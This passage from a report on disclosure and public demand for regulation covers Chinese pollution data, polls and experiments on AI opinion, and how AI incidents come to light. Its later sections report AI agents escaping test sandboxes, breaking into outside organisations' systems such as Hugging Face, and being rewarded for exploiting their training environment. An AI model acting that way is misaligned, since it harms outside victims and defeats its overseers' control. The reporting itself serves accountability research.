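The false readings seem to have reassured people. Once the automatic monitors were running, online searches for face masks tripled and searches for air filters rose by 20 percent, although the air was no worse than before. Residents could partly see the smog for themselves, yet they still relied on the official figures enough to take fewer precautions. This supports the first part of the assumption, that distorted information changes beliefs. But officials falsified readings mainly to satisfy their superiors, so the study doesn't show what a campaign aimed at the public could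 achieve.

### Protecting oneself and asking for a rule

In 2013 China began to publish real-time readings from pollution monitors in 337 cities. *From Fog to Smog* (Barwick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used bank card transactions, air purifier sales and death records to study how people responded. Purifier sales rose from 11,000 a month in 2012 to more than 25,000 after the programme began. People also made fewer trips when the air was bad. After 2013, a doubling of pollution reduced card transactions by 1.4 percentage points, and those for easily postponed outings, such as visits to restaurants or amusement parks, by 2.6 to 5.5 points. Stanford SCCEI's *Public Disclosure of Real-time Pollution Data in China* summarises an earlier version of the study.

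These precautions appear to have saved lives. After the programme began, a doubling of pollution was associated with 1.2 to 2.3 percent fewer deaths than before, or about 114,000 fewer deaths a year among people aged 60 and over. The researchers valued the health benefits at $14.9 billion a year or more, against costs of $1.4 billion, which included the purifiers and the outings people gave up. The estimates cover everything that changed with the programme, including the news coverage. The *People's Daily*, a leading government newspaper, went from using words such as "smog" on two days a month to using them on 16. The pollution figures might have had less effect if they had been published online without this coverage.

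These responses show that people protected themselves, but not whether they also wanted stricter limits on factories and cars. The nearest evidence is a national survey in which concern about the environment rose after the programme began, mainly in heavily polluted cities. But concerned people may buy an air purifier instead of demanding regulation. A household with a purifier gains less from cleaner outdoor air, so it may care less about regulation, though it may also care more because it now knows what the pollution costs it. Residents of richer cities were better able to limit their exposure, so some of the most influential people may have needed regulation least.

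One sign of political demand came before the disclosure: China launched the programme after a public outcry over the scarcity of official data. People can therefore object to missing information without knowing what it contains, as sceptical readers do in the theory of unravelling. But the Chinese public knew that the air was bad and that the government controlled the figures. People living near a factory that emits an odourless gas might not know they have anything to protest about.

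Better data can also lead to stricter rules without public pressure. Greenstone and colleagues credit the automatic monitors with contributing to China's "war on pollution". The monitors gave the central government more accurate reports on its local officials, which is how information would lead to regulation under a technocratic government.

### Voters who prefer good news

Shapiro links public doubt about climate change to two-sided news coverage. Denter (2025), in *Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction*, offers a different explanation for why governments did so little for so long. In his model, voters would rather not believe the bad news, so inaction doesn't require anyone to mislead them.

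The model is based on *anticipatory utility*, the pleasure or distress people feel now when they think about the future. A voter receives news about whether climate change is mild or severe. She can't turn bad news into good news, but she can decide how seriously to take it. She chooses whichever reading makes her feel better about the future, then votes sincerely for the policy that seems best given what she now believes.

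Suppose a strict climate policy costs each voter 1 and has no benefit if climate change is mild. If climate change is severe, everyone suffers some damage even under the strict policy, and a lenient policy adds 2 to that damage. The unavoidable damage might be moderate (0.5) or catastrophic (3).

| Policy the voter expects | Loss if climate change is mild | Loss if severe, with moderate damage | Loss if severe, with catastrophic damage |
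|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Lenient | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

When the damage would be catastrophic, the voter feels better believing that climate change is mild, whichever policy she expects. So she dismisses bad news and takes good news more seriously than it deserves. If she starts out thinking there is a 25 percent chance that climate change is severe, her estimate won't rise above that. She would vote for a strict policy only if her estimate were above 33 percent, so she votes for a lenient one. Politicians who want to win propose lenient policies, even though in the model they know that climate change is severe.

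With moderate damage, the outcome depends on whether voters trust the government to act. A voter who is sure that it will act would lose 1 if climate change turned out to be mild, because the strict policy would be wasted, but only 0.5 if it turned out to be severe. She is therefore willing to take bad news seriously, and in this example she remains willing as long as she thinks the chance of a strict policy is at least 83 percent. Voters who trust the government that much believe the news, so politicians can propose the right policy, while voters who trust it less ignore the news and get the lenient policy they expected.

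The argument counts against trying to win support by describing a danger in the starkest terms. In the model, portraying severe climate change as a catastrophe removes the good outcome altogether. The argument also implies that disclosure has limited effect, because the public might ignore a company's measurements even if the company published all of them.

Denter's basic model relies on the assumption that a false belief does not harm the voter who holds it. This is reasonable for voting because, as Downs argued, one vote almost never decides an election, but it is much less reasonable for someone deciding whether to wear a mask, because she breathes the air herself. That difference could explain why Chinese residents responded so strongly to accurate air-quality readings when protecting themselves, and it is a reason not to assume that their political views changed as much.

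Denter intends the model as an alternative to explanations based on lobbying and misinformation, but the two can work together. An industry can easily influence voters who give good news too much weight by supplying it. In what he describes as a first quick look at data, Denter finds patterns consistent with the model. Surveys about AI give less support to the model's account of trust. In seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found no relationship between trust in government and support for regulating AI. But their question may not measure the kind of trust in the model, which is confidence that the government will choose the right policy.

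### Reassuring and alarming messages about AI

Experiments can test both parts of the assumption at once by randomly giving people different information and then asking what rules they want. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, did this with 2,142 Americans. Some read a short text about how AI can save energy, others read one about how much energy AI consumes, and a control group read nothing. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. Participants then answered questions, mostly on scales from −100 to 100.

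| Outcome | Change after the positive text | Change after the negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

Both texts changed beliefs a great deal but support for regulation only a little. The evidence that positive messages lowered support, as the abstract reports, is weak. Support fell by 4.2 points after the positive text, and a fall that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time if the text had no effect, which just misses the usual 5 percent threshold. The journalist's version alone meets the threshold, with a fall of 6.0 points. The rise in support after the negative text is more reliable.

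If the texts affected support only by changing beliefs about the environment, each one-point change in belief changed support by about a fifth of a point (4.2 ÷ 20.5, or 5.4 ÷ 29.4). At that rate, moving someone from the most negative belief on the scale to the most positive would lower their support by only about 40 points, compared with the control group's average support of 41.7. Most people therefore seem to want rules for reasons other than what they think AI does to the environment. A message about a harm that worried them more might change their support more.

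The positive text was mostly about energy use in buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general, which complicates the comparison. The positive text's focus probably explains why it raised support for heating and cooling subsidies so much. The texts also differed in how they affected people's broader views of AI. The negative text made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by 10.5 points, but the positive text did not clearly make them more optimistic. Bad news about one harm may therefore affect people's view of the whole technology more easily than good news does.

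Attempts to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour often have small effects. Brodeur and colleagues cite a review of more than 430 studies in which such attempts raised this behaviour by 2 to 12 percentage points. Education and feedback were among the least effective methods, and financial incentives and comparisons with other people were among the most effective.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a larger experiment in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. The 11,418 participants read either nothing or a statement by a fictitious politician about AI, automation and the economy. An optimistic version promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology, a pessimistic version warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and a balanced version combined the two. The researchers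 then asked participants whether politicians should intervene.

In the control group, 64 percent said yes. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 and the balanced one by 4.0. All three changes are statistically significant. The optimistic statement affected only people who had been pessimistic, the group an industry would most want to calm. The pessimistic statement increased worry about jobs mostly among people who had been optimistic.

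The alarming statement had more than twice the effect of the reassuring one. If the same were true of real information, a company would gain more by hiding an alarming fact than by reassuring people. The comparison is rough because the two statements may not have been equally strong. In the environmental experiment, the two effects were similar in size.

The question about intervention was also very general, since "intervening" can mean supporting AI as well as restraining it. When Battiston and colleagues asked about specific policies, the pattern largely disappeared. Support for tighter rules on big technology companies rose slightly after every statement, including the optimistic one, but the pessimistic statement raised support for a tax on robots compared with the optimistic one.

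At the end of the survey, participants could sign a real petition about AI. The pessimistic statement did not make them more willing to sign one. The optimistic statement made them less willing by 3.0 points. The balanced statement lowered willingness by 3.5 points, even though it increased the number of people who wanted politicians to act. Only about 3 percent of the sample went on to sign.

About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference between the groups. With perhaps 750 people in each group, they could have missed a small lasting effect. Two of the three countries had also gone through elections and political crises in the meantime. The researchers add that the effects of such appeals generally fade sooner than those of factual information. A single message is also very different from a long campaign, which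 repeats its message as people start to forget it.

Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of AI performing the task the workers did most often in their jobs. These videos were closer than a politician's speech to facts about what an AI system did. The videos affected support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution, so a concrete demonstration may affect views on specific rules where a speech does not.

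### Who already wants rules

People who see more danger in AI want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 Americans from February and March 2026, in which 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 83 percent among people who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country, 57 percent among those who expected equal good and bad, and 43 percent among those who expected a very positive impact. Lundgren and Tallberg found the same connection among 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

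These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. Someone who distrusts technology companies or likes regulation in general may also both expect harm from AI and want rules for it. Even if beliefs about AI caused the whole difference in the Annenberg survey, making the most pessimistic Americans as hopeful as the most hopeful ones would still leave more than four in ten of them saying the government had done too little.

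Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who knew more about AI supported regulation more. A European analysis, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), suggests that knowledge itself may not increase support. People who were interested in AI and looked for information about it were more aware of the European Union's rules, but this didn't lead directly to support for regulation. Their view of whether the existing rules went far enough did predict support. If so, a company could also lower the demand for new rules by persuading people that the present ones are adequate, without disputing the harm.

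The public seems skeptical of the industry's statements. In June 2026 the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults at its own expense. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 43 percent thought the rules proposed by AI companies were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and a third didn't know enough to judge. In the same survey, 89 percent wanted companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. But people can distrust what a company says and still fail to notice what it leaves out, as the laboratory experiments on missing information showed.

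Support also depends on how pollsters ask. The AI Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight wordings. Asked to choose between a local data centre with no AI-specific rules and a ban on it, 57 percent chose the ban, but only 38 percent did when the data centre came with safeguards. Wording can therefore matter more than anything participants read in the two experiments, and comparisons over time mean little unless the question stays the same.

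Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that in the institute's January 2025 poll, 73 percent chose mandatory safety measures and 7 percent preferred no regulation. In June 2026 the figures were 78 and 8 percent. The small rise in support for safety measures may reflect a change in wording, because the earlier option also required companies to get approval from a government board before releasing a system, which some people may have disliked.

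Voters may also want a rule without caring about it enough to influence an election. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument* in May and June 2026. Although 27 percent said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, only 6 percent of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. These voters accept the frightening belief instead of rejecting it as Denter's do, but the political result may be similar, because a politician can ignore a worry that changes few votes.

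### Opinion before and after the incidents of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a controlled test in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. If news of harm raises the demand for regulation, polls from before and after the incident might show it.

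The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same question about regulation in two survey waves, and most of the same people answered both times. The share who said "too little" was 65 percent in February and March and 68 percent between 16 June and 19 July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The difference could easily be chance. It is also little evidence of the incident's effect, since the second wave ended before most of the details were public. Both waves are better treated as a baseline for later surveys.

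Over the same months, opposition to building new data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent. People's general view of AI did not worsen, so the change seems to concern the data centres themselves. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) mentions protests in dozens of states and a pause in permits for large data centres in New York and Texas. As with a local factory, people living near a data centre know where it is and whom to complain to.

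Quinnipiac University's polls do cover the period after the incident. In April 2025, 44 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported 55 percent for March 2026, from a sample of 1,397 with a margin of error of 3.3 points. On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at 53 percent. Concern had risen by 11 points in the year before the incident, then stayed level through the summer in which it happened.

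A poll by Reuters and the research company Ipsos points slightly the other way. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39 percent of 1,277 adults said in September that AI was having a negative impact on society, the highest share since the question was first asked in March. The share was 36 percent in August, but a 3-point change could be due to chance in samples of this size. Both polls also came after the incident, so any real rise between them would more likely reflect September's news, when an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger to humanity and major AI companies called for a slowdown.

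| Question, in identical or near-identical form | Pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the government done too little to regulate AI? | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 65% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 68% (Jun–Jul 2026) |
| Do you oppose new data centres in your area? | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 49% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 61% (Jun–Jul 2026) |
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? | Quinnipiac University | 55% (Mar 2026) | 53% (Sep 2026) |
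| Is AI having a negative impact on society? | Reuters/Ipsos | 36% (Aug 2026) | 39% (Sep 2026) |

Only the first two rows concern what people want governments or developers to do, and the data in both end before the public knew much about the incident. The last two rows measure perceived harm. Other autumn polls found large majorities in favour of caution. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Without earlier answers to the same questions, these figures can't show whether the incident changed people's views.

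Polls of this size would also miss an effect as large as the ones in the experiments. If the incident moved everyone who heard about it by 6.7 points, as much as Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement did, and half the public heard about it, the national figure would rise by about 3.4 points. That is less than the uncertainty in Annenberg's comparison, which was nearly 5 points in each direction even with more than 1,300 people questioned each time. Flat polls therefore rule out only a dramatic change in opinion.

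### Telling people about an incident

The research company Engagious came closest to testing whether knowing about an incident changes support for regulation. It held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), doesn't name a sponsor and describes its aim as finding a persuasive case for safety rules.

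In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script quoted warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to make catastrophic risk believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect", that participants no longer dismissed catastrophic risk as scaremongering, and that many were horrified.

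The groups had no control condition, and the script changed in other ways between rounds. For example, the later version added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction and dropped an argument that AI makes people stupid. News coverage also changed during the two weeks between rounds. Focus groups are small, and their participants influence one another.

Even taken at face value, the result mostly shows that the story of the attack changed what people thought could happen. In the first round, participants already supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. One of the six would require AI companies to report incidents of concern. Conservatives accepted regulation reluctantly in both rounds and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. The story therefore had little room to change which policies participants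 favoured, though it might have changed how strongly they felt or how they would vote.

There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers told a random half of the participants about a real AI incident and then asked everyone the same question about regulation. Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. If about 65 percent of people already want more regulation, about 1,400 participants in each half would usually be enough to detect a rise of 5 percentage points. A follow-up some months later could test whether the effect lasts.

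Such an experiment would measure how people respond once they know about an incident, but many people are unaware of such incidents. Most participants in Engagious' groups had never heard of the Hugging Face attack before they took part, although it was among the most widely reported AI incidents of the year.

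## How AI incidents become public

The public learns of an AI incident only if someone notices it, recognises what it is and reports it. An *AI incident* is an event, in testing or in use, in which an AI system caused harm or did something its operators had not authorised. A *near miss* is an incident that did little or no harm but could have done more. The *reporting rate* is the share of incidents that reaches the public record. Nobody knows this rate, because nobody has a list of unreported incidents, but researchers have described the steps at which incidents are lost and which incidents are most likely to be lost.

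### Where incidents drop out

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters: the harm must be detectable; someone must recognise it as a failure of an AI system; someone must make a record of it that survives; the record must reach a person who reports it; the database must pick up the report; and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

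One example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem. At the other extreme, an American chatbot produces something shocking, the output spreads on social media and the company issues a statement.

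The chances of passing each of the six filters multiply. Suppose shocking chatbot outputs had an 80 percent chance of passing each filter and biased credit decisions had a 50 percent chance. Then 26 percent of the chatbot outputs would reach the database, but only 1.6 percent of the credit decisions. Someone who counted entries would think the shocking outputs were about 17 times as common as the biased decisions, even if both were equally common.

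Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to over-represent sudden, novel harms to English-speaking people with the means to complain. Slow harms that affect many people a little are the most likely to be left out. The lung damage in the factory town is such a harm, since it builds up gradually and has other possible causes.

The developer is the only possible source of information about some near misses in testing. If a system breaks out of its limits inside the developer's own network and harms nobody outside, there is no victim to complain and nothing for a journalist to see.

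Two of the best-known databases rely mainly on the press. The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on people who send in articles, and most of them send in what they happen to read. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it, it had received 5,866 submissions, which its editors had turned into 1,460 incidents. Of those submissions, 84 percent came from 123 named contributors. A monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had 9,218 incidents. It uses language models to sort clusters of news stories and can count one event twice if the stories appear more than four days apart, so its larger total doesn't mean that the OECD has found six times as much harm.

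An incident database may capture very little of a widespread problem. Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using figures that OpenAI had published about its own users, they estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots and users behave like OpenAI's. A bad reply is also a much milder event than the suicides that newspapers report.

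The example also suggests that a company can look worse for being open, whereas the theory of unravelling implies that the silent company should look worse. OpenAI disclosed that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. As of May 2026, Google had not released an equivalent figure for its Gemini chatbot. OpenAI's disclosure became the basis of one of the 12 AIID entries for 2025. That entry and one about chatbot personas account for nearly all of the 10,000 to 110,000 cases of harm that the 12 entries cover. A reader who took the database at face value might conclude that OpenAI's product was more dangerous than Google's, when OpenAI had only published more information.

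### What companies tell their investors

Listed companies in the United States also file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in which they must disclose what is *material*, meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether AI incidents appear in these filings. They matched 307 AIID incidents (2019–2026) to 21 listed companies, then searched each company's filings from the 12 months after each incident.

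| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit or investigation, but not the incident itself | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant, covering both the technology and the type of harm for just 84 of the 278 incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla also read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents in the last two rows and found nothing that their search had missed.

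The few incidents that companies did report had mostly cost them money or led to legal trouble. The property company Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for winding down a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm. General Motors reported $478 million related to the suspension and restructuring of Cruise, its self-driving car company. The sample also included 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content and 57 involving errors by generative AI. None of these incidents or the legal cases that followed from them appeared in the filings.

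These results measure whether companies disclosed incidents to investors, not whether they kept them secret from the public. The AIID draws largely on press reports, so the public could already have read about most of the 307 incidents. An incident that a company kept to itself would not be in the AIID, so the study could not have counted it. Chincholikar and Chawla also stress that a company may have had no duty to report an incident, or may have discussed it somewhere other than in its filings.

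In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used a less strict test, asking only whether a company had warned investors about the type of harm, even if it never mentioned the incident. They combined three databases and found 1,901 incidents for which a company had filed reports both before and after the incident. Language models did most of the sorting into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples.

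In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, which owns Google, had already warned investors about that type of harm and did so again in its next report. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet mentioned no risk of that type in its filings before or after the changes.

Companies warned of the relevant risk both before and after 845 of the incidents (44 percent), only after 99, and only before seven. For the other 950 (50 percent), they gave no warning before or after. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

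Companies had warned in advance of 1 percent of the harms to society. To test whether chance could explain this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, which raised the figure to 29 percent. A failing product can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits, whereas damage to public debate is an externality that rarely gives any one person grounds to sue. The researchers could not observe these costs to companies, so they can't rule out that companies left out some risks that were expensive to them.

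Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies never mentioned fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases. Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised. Such a warning can be true and still leave readers thinking nothing has happened yet. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define which AI incidents are material, which might bring more of them into the filings.

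Neither study covers privately held developers. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, this leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI, and the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents at private developers became public in 2026. The best documented is the July attack on Hugging Face. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems and that it didn't know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

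OpenAI seems to have learned of its own role in the attack on Hugging Face largely by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July, apparently without suspecting its own agents. On 19 July, OpenAI began to investigate a break-in on its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials found in that investigation. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

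| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early escapes from OpenAI's test environment | By late May | Late May | 26 August | OpenAI |
| Attack on Hugging Face | About 9–16 July | 20 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role: 21 July) | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models enter the systems of three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
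| Escape during OpenAI's training of a model | 20 September | By 25 September | 25 September | OpenAI |
| Two incidents that OpenAI rated critical | Months before October | Apparently months later | 16 October | OpenAI |

Some of these dates are less certain than others. The dates of the attack on Hugging Face come from California's later lawsuit against OpenAI, as summarised in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). Tom's Hardware places the attack on the weekend of 11 July. The starting date for Anthropic comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* confirms that the models breached three organisations on three separate occasions.

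*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on 10 September that Anthropic had found a fourth case. A week later, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) described OpenAI's new system for reporting such events, which the company published together with six more incidents. On 16 October OpenAI disclosed another four, including the two critical ones in the table, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

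Meta also disclosed an incident in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and Google has disclosed one too. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* links incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to a single contractor, Irregular, which ran security tests for all four. These incidents are therefore not independent evidence of how often each developer's own precautions fail. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed a human error in setting up the tests and said the models had not subverted any safeguards. His explanation illustrates the second filter in the funnel, because a strict editor might class these events as human error and leave them out of a database of AI failures, even though the models entered other organisations' systems.

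The attack on Hugging Face is the only case in the table in which the victim was the first to disclose the incident. It became public within about a week, while OpenAI took around three months to disclose the escapes of late May. A victim that detects an attack and discloses it can make the delay much shorter, but many incidents in testing have no such victim.

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, has compiled 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median delay from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully explained the root cause in 24 percent of cases and named the exact model and version in 12 percent. The typical delay across all incidents is probably longer, because the list excludes undisclosed incidents.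 The 70 days also include the time before the company found out, so they don't measure how long companies kept quiet.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the safety of its tests. He alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times in internal testing and told the public about only 27 of these cases. Infobae's article attributes the figures to the lawsuit, although its headline says that OpenAI admitted the losses of control. If the figures are right, OpenAI disclosed about a third of the detected incidents, and any undetected ones would lower that share. The cases may differ widely in seriousness, so the figures don't show what share of the serious ones OpenAI disclosed.

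According to Inc. Russia, the state also says that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations that its agents had entered their systems, and that most of these cases had not been public before. The lawsuit mentions Australian government websites, among others. The organisations could have told the public, but an organisation may not want its customers to know that an intruder has entered its systems.

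Bonta's office demanded information from OpenAI on 30 September. He says the company answered with a 14-page letter about facts it had already disclosed, without the documents he had asked for. He also says the pause in training and evaluation that OpenAI announced on 25 September lasted only five days. If so, the public heard about the pause but not how soon it ended.

OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. It says it investigated the attack on Hugging Face thoroughly, published a technical report and strengthened its monitoring. It adds that all major developers face such risks and that the lawsuit singles out one company. In Inc. Russia's account of the reply, OpenAI doesn't address the gap between 80 and 27.

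The lawsuit concerns unreported incidents, not shelved research. A company shelves research when it withholds a completed study because of the findings. Outsiders can rarely prove this without internal documents or testimony from insiders, since they would have to know that the study existed and why it wasn't published. OpenAI's technical report is slight evidence against the idea that the company publishes only flattering results, because the report includes the finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment instead of doing the task as intended. But attorneys general and other AI companies were already demanding answers by then, so the report provides little evidence of what OpenAI would publish if nobody were asking.

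OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside research groups, including METR and Apollo Research, study its internal systems. Apollo may examine only the models and training periods that it and OpenAI have agreed on in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. Even if every result is published, OpenAI's influence over which models Apollo studies could affect Apollo's findings, much as industry funding affected findings in the research on heart drugs.

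### Late detection, caution and deliberate silence

Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were responsible for the incident. On OpenAI's timeline, most of that delay was late detection rather than withholding, because the company took about nine of those days to work out that its models were responsible and then told the public within a day.

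OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team saw models reaching the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

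These near misses are harder to classify because, although some employees knew about them for three months before the public did, it isn't clear that anyone senior decided to keep them quiet. The team that saw the first escapes may have treated them as a technical problem. California says that OpenAI interpreted the June alarm as part of a test of the models' abilities. A company can fail to report what its staff know without anyone deciding to hide it.

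Even after a developer understands an incident, it may have good reasons to wait before disclosing it. Describing a security flaw before someone has fixed it could help other attackers. Hal Lonas, the chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days was far too long, but that the right delay depends on how long the repairs take. Jack Nelson, the head of security at the software company Ivanti, said that a company may need to warn its users before it tells the public.

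This reason no longer applies once the repair is complete. Lahav said that Irregular fixed its error on the same day. If the errors in all the tests involved were fixed that quickly, an open flaw can't explain why months passed before the developers spoke. But they may not have known what their models had done, because correcting a setting doesn't reveal what happened while it was wrong.

Another reason to wait is that early accounts can be mistaken. OpenAI's first account of the attack differed materially from Hugging Face's on how the agents got in. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were demanding more detail, while OpenAI said it would publish a report after a full review. It brought in outside reviewers and published the report on 26 August. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*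 that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

Fear of legal consequences probably also plays a part. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew who was behind it. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had demanded information from OpenAI, and other states had told it to preserve its documents. Any company in that position has reason to say as little as possible. This would fit California's account that OpenAI informed the affected organisations privately but left most cases out of the public record. A wish to avoid bad publicity would lead to the same behaviour, so this behaviour alone isn't evidence of which motive OpenAI had.

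If developers had to log when their staff first saw an incident, understood it, fixed its cause and told those affected, investigators could at least see how much of any delay in disclosure came after the fix. Without such a log, a company that deliberately stays silent can pass for one that failed to detect the incident, just as companies in Dye's model that withhold their gas measurements can pass for ones that never took any. As of 30 November 2026, companies still decided how, when and what to report after such incidents, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

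## Who must be told about an AI incident

A few laws require developers to report some incidents, but under most of these laws the report goes to an official who is not required to publish it. Officials can use the report to supervise the developer, but citizens who never hear of it have no reason to change their view of the harm or the rules they want.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
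|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | A "critical safety incident", which usually means serious harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same definition | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
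| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | European AI Office | No general duty to publish | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company judges it material | The SEC and investors | The company's filing | Depends on the case |

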